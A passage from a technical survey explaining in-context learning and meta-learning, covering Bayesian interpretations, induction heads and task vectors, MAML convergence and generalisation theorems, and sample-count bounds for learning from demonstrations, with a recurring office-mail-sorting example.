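The five office messages fit both the staff's rule and the document rule. If pretraining made the staff's rule three times as probable as the document rule, the odds are still 3 to 1 after the five messages, and the model puts a message about a courier at the door in "now" with a probability of 75%. The next labelled message on which the rules disagree would rule one of them out. If the staff mis-sort one message in ten, that message would only multiply or divide the odds by nine. A few examples can therefore be enough, as long as the right rule already has a reasonable probability.

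This account can be tested. A Bayesian learner that knows the order of the examples carries no information must ignore that order. Its predictions also must not drift, on average, when it generates further examples and adds them to the prompt, because those examples contain no new evidence. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the second requirement on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 using simple synthetic data. The predictions stayed stable over short runs of generated examples but drifted over longer ones in some settings, and Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

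Results from coin flips are more favourable. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that every model tested started out biased towards heads. Models without instruction training gave heads a probability of about 60–80% even when the prompt stated a different bias. Three example flips improved the predictions a lot, though even 100 did not fully correct them. To see how the models updated their predictions, the researchers changed the coin's probability of heads from 75% to 25% halfway through 100 flips. The predictions closely matched Bayes' rule with older flips given less weight. If each step back multiplies a flip's weight by 0.9, for example, a flip ten places back has about a third of the latest flip's weight.

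Discounting old coin flips violates Bayes' rule if the coin's bias is fixed, but it is sensible if the bias might change. Ordinary text often changes topic, so a model trained on it could have good reason to favour recent examples. The failures that Falck and colleagues found therefore count against a Bayesian learner that assumes order is irrelevant, but less clearly against the Bayesian account as a whole. *Position* (2026) similarly notes that such tests are sensitive to the prompt and to mismatched assumptions.

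Some errors don't look like sensible caution, though. In the coin tests in *BayesBench* (2026), predictions usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50% and larger ones often became far too confident.

Models can do better when they write out their reasoning. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked language models to identify fictional proteins from the results of successive experiments. The models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered directly, but modern reasoning models computed the posterior exactly when it had a formula, and came close with code execution when it didn't. This is strong evidence of ability but little evidence about the mechanism of a forward pass, because writing out Bayes' rule is different from having activations that follow it.

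### Copying circuits and task vectors

A third line of research looks for the parts of a model that learn from the examples in its prompt. Each attention layer contains several *heads*, which perform attention separately and in parallel. An *induction head* looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a text mentions "Okafor" and later reaches "Oka", the head attends to the "for" that followed the first "Oka" and makes "for" more probable as the next token. This takes two layers, because a head in an earlier layer must first record, at each position, which token came before.

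*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) presented induction heads as the main source of in-context learning in small attention-only models, based partly on experiments that removed individual heads. But literal copying can't sort the sixth office message, because that message repeats none of the other five.

A *task vector*, also called a function vector, is a more abstract summary of a task. Researchers run a model on many prompts that demonstrate the same task, average the outputs of certain attention heads, and add the result to the model's activations on a prompt without useful demonstrations. The model then often does the task. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) obtained higher accuracy by training such vectors directly. They also found that the vectors affect predictions mainly through a small set of attention heads.

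Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two mechanisms in 12 language models with up to 7 billion weights. They disabled heads by replacing their outputs with an average, then measured accuracy on 19 language tasks with ten demonstrations each. Disabling task-vector heads reduced accuracy substantially. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads while leaving the strongest task-vector heads intact reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads.

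The earlier work had instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models. The two mechanisms also seem to be related, since many task-vector heads started out as induction heads. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and task-vector heads appeared after about 16,000.

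This is the most direct evidence about real language models because it comes from intervening in the computation, but it doesn't show what happens when no stored task fits. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) reports two separate circuits in small transformers trained on Markov chains, which are random sequences where each state depends only on the one before. One circuit identified which training chain had produced the sequence, represented it as a task vector and retrieved its stored probabilities. The other used an induction head to count what had followed the current state earlier in the sequence, so it also worked on new chains.

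Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, connect task vectors to the Bayesian account. In their small transformers, the activations at a middle layer were roughly

shared average + Σₖ βₖ·(task vector k) + a part for the current token

and the proportions βₖ closely followed the posterior probabilities of the training tasks. For new tasks, the models used directions nearly at right angles to all the task vectors. On this evidence, Bayes' rule describes what the model computes for familiar tasks, and task vectors are how it does so. In one instruction-tuned language model, the corresponding proportions also shifted like a posterior as evidence accumulated. The decomposition failed on sequences with hidden nested brackets, whose history has no compact summary, so it probably does not cover everything that language models do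 with a prompt.

### Limits of learning in a forward pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence in a single forward pass. In von Oswald's construction, a five-layer model performs five gradient steps however hard the task is, whereas someone using MAML can run more. Language models can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps, because each new token requires another forward pass. Doing so probably helped the reasoning models in the protein tests.

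The prompt has to fit in the model's context window. Shen and colleagues could fine-tune LLaMA-7B on 512 examples but could not fit that many in its prompt. Newer models have much longer windows, but a support set for fine-tuning can still be too large for any of them.

The order of the demonstrations matters partly because the activations for each one depend on its position and on the tokens before it, but not on those after it. If someone pastes the five office messages in a different order, the model may put the sixth in a different tray. Averaging the predictions over several orders reduces this effect, but every extra order requires another forward pass.

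A forward pass doesn't change the model's weights, so every new request has to include the demonstrations again unless a developer saves what the model extracted from them. A stored task vector can do this for some tasks. In most of the models that Yin and Steinhardt tested, adding a task vector to a prompt with shuffled labels restored most of the accuracy lost to the shuffling. Similarly, Dherin and colleagues tried replacing their implicit weight changes, which are separate for each query, with one fixed change to the weights.

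## What is proved about learning by weight updates

Finn and Levine (2017), in *Meta-Learning and Universality*, proved that MAML, although it always learns by gradient descent, is in principle as expressive as a black-box meta-learner, which can acquire any learning rule that its network can represent. For any continuous rule that turns a support set and a query input into an answer and ignores the order of the examples, some deep enough network with suitable starting weights can approximate that rule as closely as required after a single gradient step.

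### Copying the support set into the weights

The main obstacle is that one example can change a weight matrix only by the product of a column vector and a row vector, which is a very restricted change. Finn and Levine get around this by stacking many linear layers, so that the small changes combine into a rich one. With one support example (x, y), their construction works as follows:

1. Before the step, the network outputs zero on x, so the gradient of the loss depends on the label y and carries it back through the layers.
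2. The gradient step changes the stacked layers. Each layer responds to one particular combination of support input and query input.
3. When the query x* arrives, the updated layers produce z = −α Σᵢ Aᵢ e(y) kᵢ(x, x*). Here e(y) is the label as the gradient carried it, kᵢ is 1 for the i-th combination of inputs and 0 for all others, and the matrix Aᵢ marks the result so that later layers can tell which combination occurred.
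4. The final layers read x, y and x* from z and output whatever answer the chosen rule gives.

With several examples, the gradient is an average, so z contains a count of how often each labelled input occurred. This count preserves everything about the support set except its order. The gradient step in this construction copies the examples into the weights and hardly optimises anything. The final layers do the learning, much as in a black-box meta-learner.

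The copying works only if the label can be recovered from the slope of the loss. For squared error, ½(y − ŷ)², the slope at a prediction of zero is −y, so the labels 2 and 7 give different gradients. For absolute error, the slope is −1 for both labels, so the network gets the same update from either one. The label can also be recovered from cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, but not from hinge loss, whose slope is constant over wide ranges.

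The theorem does not imply that MAML needs few examples. The rules it covers include one that ignores the support set and one that puts every message in the wrong tray. It guarantees that weights exist for each rule, but not that meta-training will find the weights for a good one. The proof also requires enormous networks. If inputs are single numbers rounded to 100 levels, there are 10,000 combinations of support and query input, and the simple version of the proof needs a layer for each. Recurrent networks that read the support set are universal too, so the two approaches are equally expressive. Finn and Levine's case for preferring MAML rests on experiments with small models.

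### How many examples a shared representation saves

To prove anything about the number of examples, theorists have to assume that the tasks have something in common. The most studied assumption is that they all depend on the same few features. Suppose each input x is a list of d numbers and the answer in task t is

y = wₜᵀBᵀx + noise

All tasks share the matrix B, which picks out k directions in the input, and each task t has its own k numbers, wₜ. In the office example, x might record a thousand properties of a message, and every firm's rule might weigh the same ten combinations of them.

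Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, analysed a simple procedure for this setting. It fits one B and a separate wₜ for each of T training tasks with n examples each, then freezes B and fits a new w to m examples of the new task. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error beyond the unavoidable noise is at most

σ²·(dk/(nT) + k/m)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The first term is the cost of estimating the dk entries of B, to which all nT training examples contribute. The second is the cost of estimating the k numbers that are still unknown for the new task. Someone learning the new task from scratch has d unknowns, and the corresponding error is σ²·d/m.

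With d = 1,000, k = 10, m = 50 and 100,000 training examples in all, the bound is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 times the noise variance, compared with d/m = 20 for learning from scratch. The 20 is not a realistic error, because 50 examples cannot determine 1,000 weights, and a model that always predicts zero has an error of only about 1 if the signal is about as strong as the noise. The number of examples needed is a more informative comparison. Learning from scratch would take about 3,300 examples, rather than 50, to bring d/m down to 0.3.

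The division of the 100,000 examples among tasks also matters, because the theorem requires n to be well above d and T to be at least 2k. Twenty tasks with 5,000 examples each roughly satisfy this, but 5,000 tasks with 20 examples each do not. Thekumparampil, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Efficient Linear Meta-Learning by Alternating Minimization*, object that with so many examples per task, one could solve each training task separately. The bound also omits a logarithmic factor on the first term, which is at least 8.5 when n is 5,000, so the figures indicate scale rather than predict an error.

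Training on thousands of tiny tasks is closer to what MAML does. Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, cover that case with a method that never tries to learn any single training task. It averages the matrix y²·xxᵀ over all training examples and keeps the k directions in which the average is largest. Answers tend to be large, in either sense, when an input points along a direction that its task uses. Squaring removes the sign, so two firms with opposite rules reinforce each other instead of cancelling out. The bound is weaker by a factor of k in the first term:

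| Earlier training | Bound, in units of σ² | Value for m = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | d/m | 20 |
| 20 tasks of 5,000 examples | dk/(nT) + k/m | 0.1 + 0.2 |
| 5,000 tasks of 20 examples | dk²/(nT) + k/m | 1.0 + 0.2 |
| 50,000 tasks of 20 examples | dk²/(nT) + k/m | 0.1 + 0.2 |

The third row is at the edge of what the theorem covers, and an error of 1.2 is no better than always predicting zero. With ten times as many tasks, the guarantee becomes useful. Tripuraneni and colleagues also prove that no method can locate the shared directions with a squared error much below dk/(nT), so a better method could reduce the first term by at most a factor of about k.

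Their method leaves some error even when the data have no noise. Thekumparampil and colleagues remove this error by alternating between fitting the wₜ and fitting B. When the noise is low, the alternating method needs roughly k² examples per training task, or 100 here.

With enough examples of the new task, learning from scratch does better than using a frozen representation. The frozen representation's error never falls below the first term, whereas the error of learning from scratch, d/m, keeps shrinking. With a first term of 0.1, learning from scratch catches up at about 9,900 examples. Tripuraneni and colleagues connect this to *negative transfer*, in which earlier training worsens performance on a new task.

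### Training tasks must cover every direction

All these bounds assume *task diversity*, meaning that the training tasks together make substantial use of all k directions. Du and colleagues require the square of the k-th largest singular value of the matrix with columns w₁ to w_T to be at least of order T/k.

Suppose one of the ten features is whether a message mentions a legal deadline, and none of the hundred firms considers it. Then no training label depends on it, so no method can learn that it matters, even with unlimited messages. If a few firms give it a little weight, a method can learn that it matters, but only with far more data.

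Bounds this good require more than the assumption that training tasks are drawn at random from the same distribution as future tasks. Du and colleagues explain that earlier work by Maurer and others, using only that assumption, gave an error that falls as 1/√T, where T is the number of training tasks. In some cases this rate cannot be improved under that assumption, even with unlimited examples of each training task. Reducing that part of the error tenfold would take a hundred times as many tasks.

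The bound also gets worse in proportion to how much the new task's messages vary in ways that the training messages did not.

*On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) extends the analysis to nonlinear features and other losses. Its bound has the same two parts, with general measures of complexity in place of dk and k, but each part is under a square root. Halving the error on the new task therefore takes four times as many examples instead of twice as many. The theorem assumes that training finds the best possible fit, that the model can represent the true features, and that inputs have the same distribution in every task.

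In all these results, more pretraining data reduces the first term but does not change k/m. This doesn't quite match practice, where models pretrained on more data seem to learn new tasks from fewer examples. *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui, 2026) proves a bound in which this happens. Its method looks for features that allow a simple predictor to solve even the most demanding training task. With more pretraining data, the method can estimate more accurately how simple the predictor can be, so it chooses better features, and the error on a new task then falls faster as the number of examples grows.

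The improvement is slow, however. The error decreases as a power of m, and the exponent falls short of its ideal value by an amount that shrinks at best in proportion to 1/ln n. Going from a thousand examples per training task to a million would only halve that amount. Fukuchi and colleagues also leave open which concrete families of features satisfy their technical conditions, so it isn't yet clear that the theorem covers any network in use.

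### Guarantees for MAML itself

Unlike the procedures above, MAML has an inner loop of gradient steps, and the most basic question about it is whether the outer loop converges. Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2019), in *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms*, proved that it does in a limited sense. Even when the loss is not convex, MAML reaches weights where the slope of its objective is smaller than any chosen ε, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε². Making ε ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds, and the theory requires 10,000 times as many samples in each round.

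First-order MAML has no such guarantee. It can stall where the slope is still of order α times the spread of the gradients between tasks. In the two-task example, it settles at 0.5, where the slope of the full objective is 0.24. The error is negligible if the inner steps are small or the tasks are alike. A variant that estimates the Hessian's effect from differences between gradients recovers the full guarantee with much less computation. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* also reviews later work on several inner steps. Convergence proofs exist for this case, and according to the theory, the steps should be smaller as their number grows.

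Convergence alone doesn't show that MAML learns anything useful. *MAML and ANIL Provably Learn Representations* (2022) proves that MAML recovers the shared directions in the linear setting above, as does ANIL, a variant whose inner loop updates only the output layer. The reason is again task diversity. The gradient for B is a product of the input and the output weights w, so a model with one w for all tasks can improve B only along that w. The inner loop gives each task its own w, and if the tasks are diverse, the updates to B reach all k directions.

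Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar (2019) instead studied tasks with convex losses that arrive one after another, a setting that Fallah and colleagues describe. They measured success by *regret*, the total loss while learning a task minus the total loss of the best fixed weights for it. By a standard result, gradient descent with a well-chosen step size has a regret of at most D·G·√m after m examples, where D is the distance from the starting weights to the task's best weights and G is the size of the largest gradient. With G = 1 and m = 100, this bound is 1 per example for a start at distance 10, but only 0.1 for a start at distance 1. An outer loop that moves the start towards the middle of the tasks' solutions therefore lowers the bound, and it helps most when those solutions are close together. Two firms with opposite rules have solutions that are far apart, so the theory guarantees little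 benefit for them, even if they share every feature.

Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2021), in *Generalization of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms*, study how well MAML's training performance carries over to new data. If the new task is one of the T training tasks, each with n examples, the excess error falls in proportion to 1/(nT), provided that the losses are strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a minimum curvature everywhere). An unseen task adds a term to the bound, and *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) notes that this term grows with the difference between the training and test distributions. Fallah and colleagues measure that difference by total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Two Omniglot tasks with different characters have no drawings in common, so their distance is 1, even though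 training on one may prepare a model very well for the other. The bound therefore gives little assurance about tasks with unseen classes, which are what few-shot benchmarks test.

*Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) proves a lower bound on how many gradient steps a MAML start saves over an ordinary one in preference tuning, which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers. The saving is at least (1/(2ημ))·ln(D₀²/D₁²) steps, where η is the step size, μ the curvature, and D₀ and D₁ the distances from the ordinary start and the MAML start to the best weights. If ημ is 0.01 and the MAML start is ten times closer, it saves at least about 230 steps. But the formula sets D₀ to the largest distance that the assumptions allow, and an ordinary start may well be closer. The theorem also applies only to the number of steps, not the number of examples.

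### Guarantees that ordinary pretraining shares

Most of these results give no reason to prefer MAML to pretraining and fine-tuning. The procedure that Du and colleagues analysed uses no query sets or second derivatives. They remark that their bounds also apply to a single dataset with many classes, if the classes are diverse enough. This case is ordinary supervised pretraining followed by fitting a new output layer. The regret bound for a single task likewise depends on the starting weights but not on the method that produced them.

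A theorem that favours MAML has to show that ordinary training reaches the wrong weights. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai prove such a result for mixtures of easy and hard regression tasks. *Meta-Learning Adaptable Foundation Models* (Block, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) gives another for fine-tuning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA keeps a weight matrix fixed and adds a correction of low rank, meaning one that acts along only a few directions. In the paper's linear model, the correct matrix for task t is A + UₜUₜᵀ, where A is common to all tasks and UₜUₜᵀ has rank k.

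Ordinary retraining on all the tasks produces A plus the average of their corrections. With three tasks and k = 1, the starting weights therefore contain a third of each task's correction. A rank-one update can add the new task's direction but cannot also remove the three partial corrections, so some error remains even with unlimited data. Block and colleagues give each training task its own low-rank correction while they train the shared matrix. They prove that with three or more tasks, the minimum of this objective is exactly A, so a rank-k update from there can fit the new task perfectly.

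The size of the advantage is less clear. Block and colleagues write that more retraining tasks make the ordinary method's error worse. The rank needed to correct its starting weights does grow with the number of tasks, T, but if the tasks' directions are perpendicular and equally strong, the remaining loss is 1/(2T), which shrinks as T grows. Their proof also assumes unlimited data for the training tasks, so the inner and outer loops minimise the same loss and the problem becomes one ordinary minimisation. The benefit comes from giving each task its own correction during training, which doesn't require MAML's second derivatives.

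Some training without a bi-level objective may resemble MAML. *Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner* (Wang, Gupta and MacLellan, 2026) studies a model that learns tasks in sequence, replays generated examples of old tasks and is penalized for moving away from their solutions. Under several local approximations, the part of its update that concerns old tasks points in the same direction as one-step MAML's update. The argument is about relearning old tasks quickly and does not extend to new ones.

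### Deep networks and unfamiliar tasks

Much less has been proved about deep networks. Du and colleagues have a result for networks with one hidden layer, but it assumes that a network of the same form generated the data and that training finds the global minimum. The known guarantee of finding that minimum may require an exponentially wide network. MAML's convergence theorem doesn't require convexity, but it guarantees only a small gradient, which a model may also reach by memorising its training tasks and ignoring the support set.

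Unfamiliar tasks violate these assumptions. Suppose a new firm's rule depends partly on an eleventh feature, which accounts for a fifth of the signal's variance. With B frozen, the error cannot fall below a fifth of that variance, however many messages the firm supplies. MAML can update all its weights, so it might eventually learn the eleventh feature. But it would have to learn that feature more or less from scratch, and the number of examples needed for that grows with d. None of these theorems shows that a few would be enough.

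## What is proved about learning from a prompt

In *task recognition*, a language model has already learned the task in pretraining, and the demonstrations only have to identify it. In *task learning*, the demonstrations have to convey a rule that is new to the model. The two require very different numbers of demonstrations, and simple counting explains much of the difference.

### Counting demonstrations

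Suppose a model knows 1,024 house rules, all equally likely, and a new office uses one of them. Nine labels of "now" or "later" can form only 512 patterns. A learner makes one guess per pattern, so even the best learner names the right rule at most half the time. Ten labels can form 1,024 patterns, so a learner needs at least ten to always name the right rule. Equivalently, singling out one of 1,024 rules takes 10 bits, and each label carries at most one.

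A label carries a full bit only if the remaining rules are evenly split on how to label the message. If "now" has a probability of 10% for every message, a label carries at most 0.47 bits, and the minimum rises to 22 demonstrations.

Random demonstrations are less efficient than this ideal. A rule that errs on more than a tenth of messages has a probability below 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, of agreeing with 100 random demonstrations. Even with 1,023 wrong rules, the chance that any rule this inaccurate fits all 100 is under 3%. In *A Mechanism for Sample-Efficient In-Context Learning for Sparse Retrieval Tasks*, Abernethy, Marinov and colleagues (2023) construct a transformer that needs about (1/ε)·ln|F| demonstrations to find a rule with error ε in a class of |F| rules. In their tasks, the answer is one token of the input or the sum of a few. The transformer also has to find where each example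 ends, so it compares possible pairs of separators and keeps the pair that splits the prompt into the most plausible pieces of text.

Both counts grow with the logarithm of the number of rules. With a million rules, a model would need at least 20 labels instead of 10.

Estimating a new rule can take more examples than identifying a known one. Suppose the answer is a weighted sum of 20 input numbers, with weights the model has not seen before. Each noiseless example gives one equation, so 20 examples determine the weights, but infinitely many sets of weights fit 19 examples. If the rule were one of 1,024 known weighted sums, a single noiseless example would almost certainly identify it, because two different rules practically never give exactly the same answer to a random input.

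Many tasks fall between these extremes. If a model has learned in pretraining that the weights always lie in a certain 10-dimensional space, 10 noiseless examples are enough. A shared representation gives the same saving when learning by weight updates. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) proves error bounds for nonlinear families of tasks with such shared structure, and separates the effects of the number of pretraining tasks and prompt length.

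### When a prompt identifies a known task

A language model must also handle prompts that look unlike its training text. A biography might give a person's name, nationality and occupation. A prompt that lists names and nationalities goes straight from one person's nationality to the next person's name, which biographies rarely do. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, asked when the task can still be identified. In their model of pretraining, each latent concept, or task, generates documents through a hidden Markov model, a Markov chain whose unseen states each generate a token.

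The condition compares the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average evidence per example for the right task over another, with the evidence that the unnatural jumps can destroy. If each example supplies 3 bits and the jumps destroy 1, the odds in favour of the right task typically grow fourfold with each example. Odds that start at 1 to 1,023 are about even after five examples and about 1,000 to 1 after ten. If the evidence exceeds this loss for every alternative task, the predictions become optimal as the number of examples goes to infinity.

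Both the inputs and the labels can give evidence about the task, so longer examples help. The proof assumes that the model has learned the pretraining distribution exactly and that the prompt's task comes from that distribution. In-context learning failed when Xie and colleagues gave a small transformer prompts from concepts absent from its training data.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved the first guarantee for a finite number of demonstrations, and it allows for imperfect pretraining. Given enough demonstrations, the model's error is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ, and the number needed grows at most polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ. The theorem assumes that every task has some minimum probability in pretraining, that neighbouring passages are nearly independent, and that the best answer is clearly more probable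 than the next.

The result also requires every token to have a probability above some constant c₂ under every task, and the KL divergence between tasks to exceed log(1/c₂) per example. A single token always contributes less than log(1/c₂) to that divergence. The label in this setting is a single token, so the tasks must also differ in their inputs. For example, the theorem does not cover two firms that get the same kind of mail but sort it by different rules.

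This also explains why the task can still be identified when the labels are randomly flipped, as Wies and colleagues prove. They conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. That is right for their setting, but they largely assume it from the start, and they leave open the question of tasks outside the pretraining distribution.

### Recognition and learning in one model

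*Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) analyses a Bayesian learner that both recognises tasks and learns them. Its pretraining tasks are linear rules that come in groups. Demonstrations shift probability between groups, which amounts to recognition, and move the estimate within each group, which amounts to learning.

A simplified version has one weight w per task. In half the pretraining tasks w is near 1, and in the other half near −1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group. The new task has w = 0.2, all inputs are 1, and the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 1. If the noise in the demonstrations happens to average zero, Bayes' rule gives:

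| Demonstrations | Odds for the group near 1 | Estimate of w | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 7 to 1 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 790 to 1 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| 400 | practically certain | 0.36 | 0.03 |

The first 20 demonstrations make the error about eleven times larger, because they point to the nearer group and the learner then predicts as if the new task were typical of that group. Hundreds more are needed to correct this. Lin and Lee call the initial rise "early ascent" and offer it as an explanation for why a few demonstrations do worse than none on some language tasks.

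The same reasoning suggests that wrongly labelled demonstrations can help at first, if their inputs point to the right group, but do harm once the learner starts to fit the wrong labels. Lin and Lee observed this reversal in several language models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4.

### What more pretraining cannot remove

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split the error of a prompted model into two parts:

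expected squared error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The *Bayes gap* is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the prediction of an ideal learner, which knows the task distribution and applies Bayes' rule exactly. The *posterior variance* measures how uncertain even the ideal learner remains about the answer. If the answer has a mean of 6 and a variance of 1 given the demonstrations, and the model predicts 6.5, its expected squared error is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Better pretraining could remove the 0.25, but only more demonstrations can reduce the 1.

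The split holds for any model under squared error. The bound on the Bayes gap is more specialised, because it covers a transformer that gives every demonstration equal attention. With N pretraining prompts of p examples each, inputs of d numbers and the smoothest predictors that the theorem covers, the gap is at most of order

(pN)^(−2/(d+3)) + 1/N

leaving out logarithms. For d = 20, halving the first term takes about 2,900 times as much pretraining data. This is the price of assuming little about the tasks beyond smoothness.

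For the posterior variance, Wakayama and Suzuki consider a mixture of task types, such as linear rules and curves of a certain kind. They prove that uncertainty about the type vanishes exponentially with the number of demonstrations, k. Leaving out a factor that depends on the size of the answers, its contribution to the error is at most

((1 − a)/a)·e^(−Dk/2) + (T − 1)·e^(−Ck)

where a is the right type's probability before any demonstrations, T is the number of types, D is the average evidence per demonstration, and C also depends on how erratic that evidence is.

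Even with exponential decay, the second term can take many demonstrations to become small. If D and the two measures of erratic evidence are all 1, C is 1/12, and with ten types it takes 82 demonstrations to bring the term below 0.01. But in an experiment with two types, a transformer needed only a few examples to come close to a learner that already knew the type. Once the type is clear, the remaining error comes from estimating the specific rule, and for a noisy linear rule it falls only in proportion to 1/k.

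*Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity* (2026) proves a minimum error for a given prompt length that holds for any number of pretraining tasks, even if the learner knows the task distribution. Once the learner knows the distribution, the pretraining tasks give no further information about the new task, because it is drawn independently of them. The result is for the worst-case distribution and doesn't apply to every distribution. For example, if every task were the same, a learner that knew the distribution would need no demonstrations.

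### Nearly optimal linear classification

Magen and Vardi (2025) prove in *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* that a simple transformer can learn structure shared across tasks by ordinary gradient descent. In each task, the two classes scatter around opposite points, μ and −μ. The inputs have d dimensions, but μ always lies in the same k-dimensional subspace and is always at distance R from zero. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

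The model has one linear attention layer and works as follows:

1. It multiplies each demonstration's input by its label, +1 or −1, and averages the results. This gives a rough estimate of μ.
2. It multiplies the estimate by a trained matrix W, which behaves much like a projection onto the shared subspace and so removes most of the noise.
3. It takes the dot product of the result with the query input. The sign gives the predicted class.

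Leaving out constants and logarithms, the counts are:

| Quantity | Formula | d = 1,000,000, k = 10,000, R = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the new task, no earlier training | d/R⁴ | 1,600 |
| Examples of the new task, trained transformer | k/R⁴ | 16 |
| Training tasks | dk/R² | 400 million |
| Examples per training task | d/R² | 40,000 |

Even a learner that knows the subspace needs about k/R⁴ examples, which is why Magen and Vardi call the transformer almost optimal. They also describe the training requirements as independent of d, which is true only if the signal-to-noise ratio, R/√d, stays fixed as d grows.

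The theorem requires more examples per training task than learning that task from scratch would, 40,000 compared with 1,600 in this example. Thekumparampil and colleagues raised the same objection to a bound for shared representations. The logarithmic factors are also very large, and one exceeds 350,000 in this example if training is allowed to fail 1% of the time. The theorem therefore shows how the requirements scale but doesn't give a usable number of demonstrations. The experiments are more encouraging, since with d = 500, k = 30 and 20,000 training tasks, the model nearly matched a method that knew the true subspace.

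### Unfamiliar inputs and tasks

Linear attention has a weakness that more demonstrations cannot correct. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, prove that gradient-based training of one such layer, from a suitable random start, reaches the best weights for linear regression. With single-number inputs, the trained layer predicts

x·g·(average of yᵢxᵢ)

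where g plays the part of the fixed step size that made von Oswald's layer overshoot on larger inputs. For long prompts whose inputs have mean square v, the prediction is right only if g = 1/v. Least squares avoids the problem by dividing by the mean square of the inputs in the prompt.

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett also prove that training on varied inputs does not solve the problem either. If half the training prompts have v = 1 and half have v = 4, the best compromise for long prompts is g = 0.26. The answers are then about right for v = 4 but only 26% of the correct size for v = 1.

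The layer also needs many demonstrations when nothing has shifted. With more input dimensions, g becomes a matrix, and *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian, 2026) restates the resulting error bound. For 20 independent inputs of variance 1 and very long training prompts, the error is 21/M of the signal's variance after M demonstrations. Twenty demonstrations determine the rule exactly, but one attention layer needs 2,100 to reach 1% error because it takes only one gradient step instead of solving the equations.

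Zhang, Frei and Bartlett found in experiments that larger transformers with softmax attention perform better on shifted inputs, especially after training on varied ones. But *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that regression was near-perfect on familiar distributions and abruptly lost accuracy after a moderate shift. This happened partly because attention concentrated on a few demonstrations and gave little weight to the rest.

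Tasks can shift as well as inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025) study a linear attention layer trained on tasks whose weights lie in a low-dimensional subspace. If all the training tasks come from one subspace, the error on new tasks depends on the angle between their subspace and the training subspace. A layer trained only on weights along one direction would miss three quarters of the signal's variance in a task at 60° to that direction. If the training tasks come from several subspaces, the layer can also handle tasks at angles between them, even where it had no training tasks. This is the same task diversity condition, applied to a learner whose own weights stay fixed.

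*Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives a bound that isn't limited to linear attention. The error on an unfamiliar prompt is at most of order κ^(L²) times the worst error on pretraining prompts. κ, which is greater than 1, measures how far the unfamiliar prompt is from pretraining, and L measures how sharply the error changes between pretraining prompts and the unfamiliar one.

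Ambiguous demonstrations make L large. "Japan: Tokyo" and "France: Paris" fit both capitals and largest cities, so a small change to the prompt could change the answer for the United States. "Australia: Sydney" and "Turkey: Istanbul" point much more clearly to largest cities. With κ = 2, raising L from 1 to 3 increases the factor from 2 to 512, so the bound is useful only for clear demonstrations and small shifts. The proof follows the error along a straight line between two prompts, and most points on that line don't correspond to any actual text.

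### Comparing context with weights in bits

The same examples can go into a model's prompt or into its weights. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, derive an identity that covers both. They measure the gain from the examples as the number of bits saved on a new query, where an outcome with predicted probability p costs −log₂ p bits. Then

expected gain = information stored about the query + correction of the prior − decoding loss

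The *stored information* is the information about the answer that the prompt's activations or the updated weights retain. The *correction of the prior* is the loss due to the original model's mistaken expectations about answers in general. The *decoding loss* is the extra loss when the model predicts less well than the stored information allows.

Suppose that "now" and "later" are equally common in the office, but without examples the model gives "later" a probability of 90%. The five messages are enough to pick the right tray 90% of the time, but the model gives the tray they favour a probability of only 75%.

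| Term | Bits per query |
|---|---|
| Information stored | 0.531 |
| Correction of the prior | 0.737 |
| Decoding loss | −0.105 |
| Expected gain | 1.163 |

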